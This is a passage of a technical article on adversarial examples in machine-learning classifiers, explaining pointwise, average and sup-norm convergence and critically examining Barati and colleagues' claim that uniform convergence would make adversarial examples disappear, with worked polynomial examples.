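# Uniform convergence and adversarial examples: could a learner that converges everywhere have none?

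## What uniform convergence means and when it would rule out adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies within a small distance of one that the classifier labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Starting from a photograph that it labelled correctly, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output it. With "ostrich" as the wrong label, the search succeeded on all the randomly chosen photographs that they displayed. The change averaged about 0.0065 over 64 photographs, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and a viewer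 can hardly see it.

A decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models, published between 2018 and 2024, on a standard set of small photographs. The most robust model labels 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

These networks classify nearly all new ordinary images correctly, yet adversarial examples still fool them. Training evidently brings them close to the correct function in one sense but not in another. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that neural networks converge to the correct function pointwise but not uniformly, and that adversarial examples would disappear if training guaranteed uniform convergence. To judge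 that proposal, one needs to know what "uniform convergence" means, and the phrase has two quite different meanings in this literature.

### Risk, score and margin

A hypothesis is a function that a learner may output, and the hypothesis class is the set of all such functions. For a neural network with a fixed layout, each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis. The target is the correct function, which the learner tries to recover.

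Suppose there are two labels, $-1$ and $+1$. Most classifiers compute a real number, the score $s(x)$, and output its sign as the label. If $y$ is the true label of $x$, the margin is $y\,s(x)$, which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. A score of 0.3 gives a margin of 0.3 if the true label is $+1$, and a margin of $-0.3$, which is an error, if the true label is $-1$. With more than two labels, each label has its own score, and the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the others.

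The risk of a hypothesis $h$ is its probability of error on a random input from the data distribution:

$$R(h) = P\big(h(x) \neq y\big).$$

Its robust risk is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed perturbation on which $h$ errs. If the allowed perturbations are all inputs $z$ within distance $r$ of $x$, then

$$R_r(h) = P\big(h(z) \neq y \text{ for some } z \text{ within } r \text{ of } x\big).$$

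Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, uses the same definition with an arbitrary set of perturbations in place of the ball. The definition compares $h(z)$ with the label of $x$, not of $z$, so it assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change the true label. Since $x$ is within $r$ of itself, robust risk is never below risk. The difference equals the probability of drawing an input that $h$ classifies correctly and that has an adversarial example within $r$.

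This gap can be almost 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an ordinary image network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, which means a risk of about 5% and a robust risk of 100%. Linear classifiers can also have a large gap. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, again on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction was worst for the classifier, it erred on 99%, although people can still read digits under perturbations of this size.

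The linear case also shows how small changes to many pixels can add up to a misclassification. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x + b$ and each pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, against the sign of its weight when the true label is $+1$ and with that sign when the true label is $-1$. Either way, the margin falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each term in the sum may be tiny, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and every term reduces the margin. So a large margin at $x$ does not imply a positive margin throughout the ball around $x$.

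For a linear score, this calculation gives the exact worst case. For a deep network, nobody can search the whole ball, so experimenters run the strongest attacks they have and count the network's errors. Salvatore and colleagues note that a better attack might find errors that the current ones miss. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Convergence at each input, on average, and everywhere at once

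Let $t$ be the target score and $s_n$ the learned score at stage $n$ (after $n$ training examples, say). There are three common ways to make "$s_n$ approaches $t$" precise:

- Pointwise convergence: at each fixed input $x$, the error $|s_n(x) - t(x)|$ goes to zero. The speed may differ from input to input.
- Average convergence: the mean of $|s_n(x) - t(x)|$ over the data distribution goes to zero. If one averages the squared errors instead, the name is $L_2$ convergence.
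- Sup-norm convergence: the largest error over all inputs, $\sup_x |s_n(x) - t(x)|$, goes to zero. This is uniform convergence over inputs.

Sup-norm convergence implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. The standard example is $x^n$ on the interval $(0,1)$, which converges to zero at each fixed $x$. Bringing $x^n$ below 0.01 takes $n = 7$ at $x = 0.5$, $n = 44$ at $x = 0.9$, $n = 459$ at $x = 0.99$ and $n = 4{,}603$ at $x = 0.999$. No single $n$ works for all inputs, because for any $n$, $x^n$ is still close to 1 when $x$ is close enough to 1. The supremum of the error is therefore 1 for every $n$. The average error for inputs spread evenly over the interval is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero.

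To turn this into a classifier, let the true label be $-1$ everywhere on $(0,1)$, with target score $-\tfrac12$, and let the learned score be $x^n - \tfrac12$. The classifier errs where $x^n$ exceeds one half, which is the interval from $2^{-1/n}$ to 1. The width of this interval is 0.0069 at $n = 100$ and 0.00069 at $n = 1{,}000$, and the risk goes to zero as $n$ grows. But an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.1 can move any input greater than 0.9 into this interval, however narrow it is, so the robust risk stays above 0.1 for every $n$. For example, at $n = 100$ and $x = 0.95$, the classifier classifies this input correctly ($0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006), but it is wrong at 0.995, which is 0.045 away.

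If the errors are bounded, pointwise convergence implies average convergence, but the reverse can fail. For example, an interval of wrong answers can shrink as it sweeps back and forth across the line. The average error goes to zero, but the interval keeps returning to every input, so the error at a given input never settles. For adversarial examples, it matters more that both kinds of convergence allow a region of error that keeps shrinking but never disappears.

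All three definitions concern the function the learner outputs, not the best function in its class. A neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, at every input at once. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it can therefore represent functions that resist perturbation, which a linear model often cannot, but that this does not show whether training will find one.

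### Uniform convergence over a class

In learning theory, "uniform convergence" usually has a different meaning. A learner receives a sample $S$ of $m$ labelled examples and can measure the training error $R_S(h)$ of a hypothesis $h$, which is the fraction of the sample on which $h$ errs. The goal is a low risk $R(h)$, which the learner cannot measure.

If a hypothesis $h$ is fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that its training error $R_S(h)$ is close to its risk $R(h)$ given enough examples. Learning is harder because the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, typically for its low training error. If the class contains every possible function, one of them reproduces all $m$ training labels and outputs $-1$ everywhere else. That function has zero training error, but its risk could be anything.

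The remedy is to require that training error be close to risk for every hypothesis in the class at once, so that it no longer matters which one the learner picks. The class has uniform convergence if, for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size $m$ such that, whatever the data distribution,

$$P\Big(|R(h) - R_S(h)| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } h \in \mathcal{H}\Big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

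The sample size that suffices is

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. (For robust risk, Montasser gives a formula of the same shape with a different dimension in place of $d$.)

The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers on the line that output $+1$ to the right of some threshold and $-1$ to the left have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points $+1$ and the right one $-1$. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Some classes with one adjustable number, such as the signs of sine waves of varying frequency, have infinite VC dimension because they can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way. If $d$ is finite, the formula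 gives a finite sample size, and halving $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many examples. In the ordinary setting without perturbations, a class can be learned from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution exactly when $d$ is finite.

Uniform convergence over a class compares each hypothesis's error rate on the training sample with its error rate on the data distribution, whereas sup-norm convergence compares the learned function with the target at every input. Uniform convergence can hold even if the class contains a hypothesis that errs on 40% of all inputs, as long as that hypothesis also errs on about 40% of the training examples. Because an error rate is an average over inputs, a bound on the difference between two error rates does not show where in the input space the errors are.

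### Nearly always right, and never far from an error

In one example, inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and the true label is always $-1$. A hypothesis outputs $+1$ on 100 intervals of width 0.000001, centred at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995, and $-1$ everywhere else.

The wrong intervals have a total width of 0.0001, so the error rate is one in ten thousand, which is excellent by most standards. A test set of 1,000 random inputs would contain no errors about 90% of the time, and one of 10,000 would contain none about 37% of the time. But the centres of the wrong intervals are 0.01 apart, so every input in $[0,1]$ lies within 0.005 of an error. If an attacker may move the input by 0.005, the robust risk is 100%. If the attacker may move it by only 0.001, the robust risk is still about 20%, two thousand times the ordinary risk.

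Improving average accuracy does not remove the adversarial examples. Making each interval ten times narrower lowers the error rate to one in a hundred thousand, and doing it again lowers it to one in a million, but the distance from a typical input to the nearest error hardly changes. Average convergence is therefore compatible with a robust risk of 100% at every stage.

Uniform convergence over the class does not rule out adversarial examples either. The bad hypothesis belongs to the class of functions that output $+1$ on at most 100 intervals and $-1$ elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 200, so with enough data the training error of every member is close to its risk, which is 0.0001 for the bad hypothesis. The target is also in the class, since it uses no intervals. If the sample misses all the wrong intervals, both functions have zero training error, and a learner that minimises training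 error may output either. The uniform convergence guarantee still holds when the learner outputs the bad hypothesis, which has adversarial examples everywhere.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed at an explanation of roughly this kind for their own finding. They suggested that adversarial inputs may have such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet be dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that there is one near virtually every test case. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

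One of their experiments fits this picture fairly well. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058, a little over half as large, made it wrong on every image. So errors lay close to all of these images, in directions that random noise was very unlikely to hit. The experiment covers only one small network and one dataset, and it doesn't measure how much of the space around an image the errors occupy. It does show that a network can classify every image correctly under random perturbations and still misclassify every image under chosen ones, as the 100-interval classifier does.

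### When closeness at every input is enough

Sup-norm closeness rules out adversarial examples, given a margin. The argument takes one line, and most of the rest of the subject concerns whether its assumptions hold.

Take an input $x$ with true label $y$, and the ball of all inputs $z$ within distance $r$ of $x$. Suppose that the learned score $s$ is within $e$ of the target score $t$ everywhere in the ball, so that $|s(z) - t(z)| \leq e$. Suppose also that the target has margin above $e$ throughout the ball, so that $y\,t(z) > e$. Then for every $z$ in the ball,

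$$y\,s(z) \;=\; y\,t(z) + y\big(s(z) - t(z)\big) \;\geq\; y\,t(z) - |s(z) - t(z)| \;>\; e - e \;=\; 0.$$

The learned score has the correct sign at every $z$, so no adversarial example lies within $r$ of $x$. For example, if the target's margin is at least 0.3 throughout the ball and the learned score is never off by more than 0.2, the learned margin is at least 0.1 throughout the ball. The argument works for any measure of distance, including the largest change to a single pixel and the Euclidean length of the change.

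We cannot relax the margin assumption if we know only that the error is at most $e$. If the target's margin is $e$ or less at some point of the ball, a learned score could satisfy this bound and still be off by $e$ in the wrong direction there, which would make its margin zero or negative.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A learned score equal to ten times the target score can be very far from it and still give the same label at every input. Adversarial examples can also be ruled out without comparing the learned score to a target. If the learned score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and its margin at $x$ is $m$, then no error lies closer to $x$ than $m/L$. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound on this rate of change guarantees that there are no adversarial examples. They computed a bound for each layer of AlexNet. Bounds for stacked layers multiply,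 so their eight figures give roughly 790,000, even before counting the network's normalisation steps. A bound that large guarantees protection only against extremely small perturbations. They stressed that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

The basic condition needs three things, and each of them can fail separately.

The target must itself be correct, with a margin, at the input and throughout the ball of radius $r$ around it. If the target score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and has margin $m$ at $x$, it has margin at least $m - Lr$ across the ball. With $m = 0.5$, $L = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, that margin is at least 0.3, so the learned score may be off by anything less than 0.3. The allowed error shrinks closer to the boundary between the labels, and if the target score passes continuously from positive to negative, it is zero for some inputs. For those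 inputs, convergence to the target does not rule out adversarial examples, however close the learner gets. Convergence also does not rule them out if the learner converges to the wrong function, for example one that reproduces mistakes in its training labels.

Convergence must cover the perturbed inputs as well as those the data distribution produces. Suppose that all the data for the classifier built from $x^n$ lie between 0 and 0.9. The largest error on that range is at most $0.9^n$, which goes to zero, so the classifier converges uniformly on the data. From $n = 7$ onwards it makes no errors there. But if an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.2, every input above 0.8 can reach the interval next to 1 where the classifier is wrong. More than a ninth of the data therefore have an adversarial example for every $n$.

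This is probably the normal situation with images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the estimation method. The space of all images of that size has 3,072 dimensions. If the estimate is even roughly right, almost every direction an attacker can move in leads away from the natural images, into a region where the training data do little or nothing to constrain the function.

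Finally, the sample must be large enough for the error to fall below the margin. Uniform convergence describes the limit, but a classifier in use has seen only finitely many examples, and how many it needs depends on the rate of convergence. Suppose the margin is 0.1. If the largest error after $m$ examples is $1/\sqrt{m}$, anything over 100 examples is enough. If it is $m^{-1/20}$, the learner needs more than $10^{20}$ examples, so uniform convergence is of no practical use. Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether the largest error is below the margin, because the average error and the largest error can shrink at very different rates. In the 100-interval example, the error rate is only 0.0001, but the classifier is as wrong as it could be at the centre of each interval.

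## The proposal that neural networks converge pointwise and not uniformly

Barati and colleagues hoped to trace three well-known explanations of adversarial examples to a single cause, the way a trained network approaches the correct function. Szegedy and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to low-probability pockets of error, and Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that small changes add up in a roughly linear score. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the data contain features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that networks learn these features because they are useful.

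In terms of learning theory, they proposed that adversarial examples occur when a consistent learner on a "nonuniformly learnable" class does not guarantee uniform convergence. A consistent learner's risk approaches the best possible as the data grow, at a speed that may depend on the data distribution. A class is nonuniformly learnable if the number of examples needed may depend on the hypothesis the learner has to match, but not on the distribution. They also gave a plainer version, in which the probability of an error goes to zero as the sample grows but the largest possible error does not shrink as fast, which is the gap between average and sup-norm convergence.

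They wrote that their results suggest the phenomenon "would disappear" under uniform convergence, but did not present this as a theorem. The 2021 argument rests on an example with two training points, an experiment with polynomials and two experiments with networks. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati later attempted a proof in *An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), and *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) revises the account again.

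### Two training points and two sets of features

The learner is trained on two examples from the interval $[0,1]$, the input 0 with label $-1$ and the input 1 with label $+1$. The natural target gives each input the label of the nearer example, so the label changes at 0.5. The score is a weighted sum of fixed functions, called features. The learner is a maximum-margin classifier, so its weights have the smallest sum of squares that gives a margin of at least 1 at both examples.

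Suppose first that the features are the Bernstein polynomials of degree $n$,

$$b_{i,n}(x) = \binom{n}{i} x^i (1-x)^{n-i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, n.$$

At $x = 0$ all of them vanish except $b_{0,n} = (1-x)^n$, and at $x = 1$ all of them vanish except $b_{n,n} = x^n$. The cheapest way to meet both conditions is to put weight $-1$ on one, weight $+1$ on the other and nothing on the rest. The result is

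$$f_n(x) = x^n - (1-x)^n,$$

which is negative below 0.5 and positive above it for every $n$. All its labels are correct.

Now suppose that the features are Chebyshev polynomials. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_i$ satisfies $T_i(\cos t) = \cos(it)$, so it swings between $-1$ and $1$, and it swings more often as $i$ grows. To move these polynomials from $[-1,1]$ to $[0,1]$, put $u = 2x - 1$ and use $T_i(u)$. They all equal 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 0$ the even ones equal 1 and the odd ones equal $-1$. The even ones therefore do nothing to separate the two examples, while the odd ones all help equally, so the learner spreads its weight evenly over the odd ones. If $n$ is odd, there are $(n+1)/2$ of these, and

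$$g_n(x) = \frac{2}{n+1}\Big(T_1(u) + T_3(u) + \dots + T_n(u)\Big).$$

This sum has a closed form, which makes the example easy to check. By an identity in NIST's *§18.18 Sums*, twice the sum in brackets is $U_n(u)$, a Chebyshev polynomial of the second kind. The reference page *Chebyshev polynomials* uses the formula $U_n(\cos t) = \sin((n+1)t)/\sin t$. So with $x = (1 + \cos t)/2$,

$$g_n(x) = \frac{\sin((n+1)t)}{(n+1)\sin t}.$$

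For $n = 1$ this is $2x - 1$, the same straight line as $f_1$. For $n = 3$ it is $g_3 = u(2u^2 - 1)$, which is negative when $u$ is between 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$. So $g_3$ has the wrong sign for every $x$ between 0.5 and about 0.854, and by symmetry for every $x$ between about 0.146 and 0.5. At $x = 0.75$ the score is $-0.25$, but the correct label is $+1$.

The table follows from the closed form. The Bernstein classifier would have 100% and 0.5 in every row.

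| Degree $n$ | Share of $[0,1]$ that $g_n$ labels correctly | Distance from the example at 1 to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 29.3% | 0.146 |
| 5 | 63.4% | 0.067 |
| 7 | 40.1% | 0.038 |
| 9 | 57.9% | 0.024 |
| 29 | 52.6% | 0.0027 |

Barati and colleagues wrote that $g_n$ and $f_n$ assign the same label at most half of the time. This isn't quite right, because the share is above one half in the rows for $n = 5$ and $n = 9$, but it does approach one half as $n$ grows.

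Adversarial examples are puzzling because networks are right on nearly all ordinary inputs, so a classifier that is wrong on half of all inputs is a strange model of them. The example fits better if all the data lie at the two endpoints. Then $g_n$ has zero risk, but at $n = 29$ an attacker who can move the input by 0.003 can fool it every time. To fool $f_n$, an attacker would have to move the input by half the interval.

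### Both classifiers converge in the same way

Barati and colleagues attributed the difference to the mode of convergence, arguing that Bernstein polynomials guarantee uniform convergence and Chebyshev polynomials only pointwise convergence. But in this example, the two sequences converge in the same way.

Both sequences converge to zero uniformly on any closed interval strictly inside $(0,1)$. On the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, $|f_n|$ is at most $0.9^n$. For $g_n$, the sine in the numerator is at most 1 and $\sin t = 2\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ is at least 0.6, so $|g_n|$ is at most $1/(0.6(n+1))$. Both bounds go to zero, but the Bernstein sequence converges much faster. At $n = 99$, the bounds are about 0.00003 for $f_n$ and 0.017 for $g_n$.

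Neither sequence converges uniformly on the whole of $[0,1]$. Both equal $-1$ at 0 and $+1$ at 1 for every odd $n$, so the pointwise limit is $-1$ at 0, zero in between and $+1$ at 1. The largest error is therefore 1 for every $n$, as with $x^n$ alone.

By Bernstein's theorem, if one samples a fixed continuous function at $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$ and uses the sampled values as the weights on $b_{0,n}, \dots, b_{n,n}$, the resulting polynomials converge uniformly to that function. The polynomial $f_n$ is built the same way from the function that is $-1$ at 0, zero in between and $+1$ at 1. That function isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply.

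The two classifiers differ in the sign of their scores as those scores approach zero. The limit is zero throughout the interior, so it has no margin there, and a score close to it can have either sign. The Bernstein score keeps the correct sign as it shrinks, while the Chebyshev score oscillates around zero. At $x = 0.75$, the Chebyshev score is positive, negative, zero and positive for $n = 1, 3, 5, 7$, and the cycle repeats forever. So the scores of $g_n$ converge pointwise, but its labels don't converge even at a fixed input like this one.

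Uniform convergence over a class cannot explain the difference either. The Bernstein and the Chebyshev polynomials up to degree $n$ both generate all polynomials of degree at most $n$, so the hypothesis class and its VC dimension are the same. Barati and colleagues cited the good behaviour of Bernstein polynomials as evidence that this class has the uniform convergence property, which confuses the two meanings of "uniform convergence". Changing the features changes which functions have small weights, and therefore which member of the class the learner selects.

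The sequence $f_n$ does not converge uniformly, yet it has no adversarial examples near the two data points, so a lack of uniform convergence is not enough to produce them. Whether uniform convergence would prevent them remains untested, because neither sequence converges uniformly.

### Equispaced and Chebyshev grids

In their next experiment, Barati and colleagues fixed the degree at 30, kept the Chebyshev features and increased the number $m$ of training points. Each training point had the label of the nearer endpoint, $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ above. They placed the points on either an equispaced grid or a Chebyshev grid, whose points are closer together near the ends of the interval. With 30 points, neighbours on the equispaced grid are 0.034 apart. On the Chebyshev grid they are 0.052 apart in the middle and 0.0055 apart at the ends.

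They expected the classifier to converge on the equispaced grid once $m$ exceeded 30, but according to their plots it did not, even for relatively large $m$. On the Chebyshev grid, it converged with the expected number of points.

This closely resembles Runge's phenomenon, described in 1901. When a polynomial passes through equispaced points on a smooth curve, raising its degree can make it swing more widely near the ends of the interval. *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (Adcock, Platte and Shadrin, 2016) reviews a theorem that bounds these swings. Suppose a polynomial of degree $N$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ at $M+1$ equispaced points. Between those points its absolute value can still reach at least $a^{N^2/M}$, for some constant $a$ greater than 1, but can never exceed $b^{N^2/M}$, for another constant $b$. For degree 30, the exponent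 is 30 when $M = 30$, 9 when $M = 100$, and 1 only when $M = 900$. So the number of equispaced points must grow like the square of the degree to keep the polynomial bounded as the degree rises. With Chebyshev points, the number of points only needs to be the degree times some fixed constant greater than 1.

That would explain why 30-odd equispaced points were too few, though the theorem doesn't apply directly. It concerns polynomials whose values at the grid points are bounded, whereas a maximum-margin classifier only has to keep its margin above 1 there. *Error Guarantees for Least Squares Approximation with Noisy Samples in Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes Runge-like swings towards the border even when Chebyshev or Legendre polynomials are fitted by least squares to uniformly drawn points, without passing through them.

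No sequence of polynomials can converge uniformly to the labelling in this experiment, because the labelling jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at 0.5 and polynomials are continuous. A polynomial takes almost the same value just to the left and just to the right of 0.5, and no number is less than 1 away from both $-1$ and $+1$. The largest error is therefore at least 1 for a polynomial of any degree, on any grid.

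The score does not converge to a smoother function as $m$ grows either, if the classifier keeps a margin of 1 at every training point. The score must then rise from $-1$ or lower to $+1$ or higher between the two training points on either side of 0.5. As these points move together, the rise gets steeper without limit. A polynomial of degree 30 can only be very steep if it also takes very large values, so the scores eventually grow without bound on both grids.

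The degree-one polynomial $x - 0.5$ labels every input correctly, even though its score never comes near the step. On either grid, then, the learner can label every input correctly but can't converge to the step in sup norm. The experiment is best read as evidence that the placement of the training points can determine whether a classifier has stray oscillations between them. It doesn't test whether uniform convergence removes adversarial examples.

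### A one-dimensional case where uniform convergence makes the difference

*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) gives a similar example that comes much closer to such a test. The true label is $+1$ everywhere on $[-1,1]$, and the $n$ training points are equally spaced and correctly labelled. The $n^p$ features, with $p > 1$, are a constant and sine and cosine waves. Among the functions that equal exactly 1 at every training point, the learner picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest weighted sum of squares. The smaller the parameter $q$, the more strongly the weights favour the constant over the waves.

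The constant function would be a perfect answer. But many of the waves also equal 1 at every training point, because the points are too far apart to tell a fast wave from a constant. The learner therefore mixes them in. The learned score is a constant plus a multiple of

$$\frac{\sin\big((K + \tfrac12)\,n\pi x\big)}{\sin(n\pi x/2)},$$

where $K$ is the number of such waves. This ratio of sines has the same shape as $g_n$. It has a tall spike at each training point and ripples that die away with distance from it.

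If $q$ lies between 1 and $p$, the constant part shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the ripples are even smaller over most of the interval. The score therefore stays just above zero almost everywhere, and the risk goes to zero. Close to each training point, however, the ripples push the score below zero. Since the training points are $2/n$ apart, every input has such a point nearby, and an attacker who can move the input by $2/n$ can always find an error once $n$ is large enough. The robust risk goes to 1 even though the allowed perturbation shrinks to zero.

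If $q$ is below 1, the robust risk goes to zero. The weights that Narang and colleagues derived for the waves add up to at most about $n^{q-1}$, which goes to zero. Because the score equals 1 at the training points and the waves can move it only by this vanishing amount elsewhere, it converges to 1 uniformly over all inputs. This is sup-norm convergence to a target with a margin, so the adversarial examples disappear, as Barati and colleagues would predict.

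The bad case fits their account less well because its score does not converge pointwise to the correct function. The score approaches 0 over most of the interval when it should approach 1, and most labels are right only because the score keeps the correct sign. In both this example and the two-point one, the errors occur because the score is so close to zero that ripples can change its sign. Narang and colleagues link the dips to Runge's phenomenon and to the related Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of waves overshoots next to a jump.

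Their setting also rules out several other possible causes, because the input has only one dimension, the labels contain no mistakes, and the class contains the correct function. The model is still highly stylised, and the exact formulas need equally spaced data, though they report seeing the same behaviour in experiments with randomly placed training points.

### Hard training points and adversarial training

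Barati and colleagues reasoned from the Chebyshev grid that if the placement of training points controls the largest error, one could look for the best placement. They defined a learner's optimal training points as the boundary of the input space together with the points where the error between the learned and the true hypothesis is flat, averaged over all possible true hypotheses. The error is flat at its peaks and troughs, so a learner that fits the target at those points directly reduces the largest errors.

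Nobody can compute this for a realistic class, so they made two simplifications. They replaced the average over all hypotheses with an average over a chosen distribution $H$, and they used the training loss as a stand-in for the size of the error. Their "hard training points" are the set $X$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim H}\Big[\sum_{x \in X} L\big(h(x), h(x)\big)\Big].$$

The loss $L$ here compares the output of $h$ with itself instead of a true label. For the hinge loss, the usual loss of maximum-margin classifiers, this gives $\max(0,\, 1 - h(x)^2)$, which is largest where $h(x) = 0$ and zero where $|h(x)| \geq 1$. So a point is hard when the hypotheses' outputs there are close to 0, whether or not their predictions are wrong.

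To see whether the definition recovers the Chebyshev grid, they let $H$ consist of the Chebyshev polynomials $T_0, \dots, T_n$ themselves. The average loss at $x$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\big(1 - T_i(u)^2\big),$$

and for $n = 10$ they found that the Chebyshev points lie very close to its peaks. The match is good in the middle of the interval and looser towards the ends. With the same trigonometry as before, the loss at every Chebyshev point comes out at exactly 0.5, while the outermost peaks reach about 0.58.

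Two features of the objective weaken the match somewhat. First, maximizing a sum over points would crowd all the points around the highest peaks, so one has to place a single point at each local peak to get a grid. Second, the loss is zero at both ends of the interval, because every Chebyshev polynomial is $1$ or $-1$ there. By this measure the endpoints are the least useful training points, but Barati and colleagues found that leaving them out considerably damaged the trained classifier, so their definition of optimal points adds the boundary separately.

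The link to neural networks comes from shrinking $H$ to a single hypothesis, the network in training, and looking for inputs at which its loss is high. Adversarial training does almost the same thing. At each step it perturbs the training inputs to raise the network's loss, then trains on the perturbed inputs with their original labels. Barati and colleagues noted that their objective, unlike adversarial training, doesn't use the true labels or require the new points to be close to natural inputs.

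On this view, adversarial training helps because it puts training points where the error peaks, much as the Chebyshev grid does for polynomials. The analogy is appealing because an attack searches for the largest error in a neighbourhood. But the Chebyshev grid's guarantee comes from theorems about polynomials in one variable, and Barati and colleagues offered no equivalent theorems for networks.

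### The experiments on networks

In the first network experiment, Barati and colleagues used an untrained network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units each and five output classes. They drew its weights at random from a standard normal distribution. Because the network had only two inputs, they could plot their results over a square. They compared the network's labels, the loss that defines its own adversarial training points and the loss that defines the hard training points, treating each of the 100 units in the last hidden layer as one hypothesis.

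The network's loss largely followed the boundaries between its classes, while the hard training points were distributed very differently. So networks seem to have no counterpart of the Chebyshev grid, which is a single set of training points that is good for every hypothesis in the class. The best points differ even between layers of one network. Because the network never learned anything, the experiment cannot show whether training converges pointwise or in some other way.

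The second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. The networks had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, and each trained for 10 epochs. One network trained in the ordinary way on the full training set. The other trained on only a third of it, but at each step the experimenters moved the current batch's images a few gradient steps towards higher values of the hard-point objective and trained the network on the moved images as well.

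They then attacked both networks with a one-step attack, which moves each image a set Euclidean distance in the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the original image. The network trained on hard points used a third of the data, did about as well as the other on unaltered test images, and held up better under attack. It also held up better against adversarial examples made for the ordinary network, but examples made for the hard-point network fooled the ordinary one.

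These results are encouraging for hard points as a training method, but the attack is weak because its single step uses only the slope of the loss at the starting image. If the loss is flat or misleading there and rises further out, the attack misses errors that a many-step search would find, and the measured accuracy can be far above the true robust accuracy. The transfer results help a little, because examples made for another network don't depend on the slopes of the one under attack, but those examples also came from single steps.

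The design also does not show what caused the improvement. The comparison network received no perturbed images, so the gain may come mostly from training on perturbed images in general rather than on hard points in particular. A third network with standard adversarial training would have helped to separate these explanations. More importantly, neither experiment estimates the largest error over all inputs or shows that hard-point training reduces it. The claim that adversarial examples "would disappear" under uniform convergence is therefore extrapolated from the polynomials, where the example meant to support it does not converge uniformly.

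Barati and colleagues acknowledged a large gap in their account, which does not explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different architecture. They had already conceded this in the slides for their conference talk in December 2020. They thought the explanation was complete for polynomials, because the hard points are the same for the whole family and different members therefore go wrong in the same places. For networks, the random-network experiment had revealed no such common set of points. If each network's errors are just those its own training has not yet corrected, there is no obvious reason for two networks to share them. They guessed that decision boundaries which generalise well have some special property that causes the transfer, and left the search for it to later work.

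## An attempted proof that uniform learners have no adversarial examples

In a 2022 preprint, Barati and colleagues tried to turn their proposal into a theorem. They also proposed a new training penalty and an explanation, missing from their earlier paper, of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The theorem's proof has a gap at its main step, and a very simple hypothesis class shows that the gap cannot be filled.

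### Nonuniform learners and robust learners

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, compare nonuniform learning and consistency with a stricter guarantee, PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"). In all three, a large enough sample $S$ must ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the output $A(S)$ of the learner $A$ satisfies

$$R(A(S)) \leq R(h) + \varepsilon$$

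for a hypothesis $h$ in the class. In PAC learning, the sample size that suffices may depend only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whereas in nonuniform learning it may also depend on $h$.

For example, polynomial classifiers of degree $n$ on the line have VC dimension $n+1$. The class of all polynomial classifiers therefore has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. A learner can still learn it nonuniformly by minimising the training error plus a penalty that grows with the degree, but it needs more examples to compete with the best polynomial of degree 50 than with the best cubic.

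Barati and colleagues call a learner robust if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number $N$ such that any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ with more than $N$ examples satisfy

$$\sup_x |A(S)(x) - A(S')(x)| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Their Theorem 2.4 states that every nonuniform learner is robust.

This definition measures stability, not correctness. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs $+1$ satisfies it, although it is wrong on every input whose label is $-1$.

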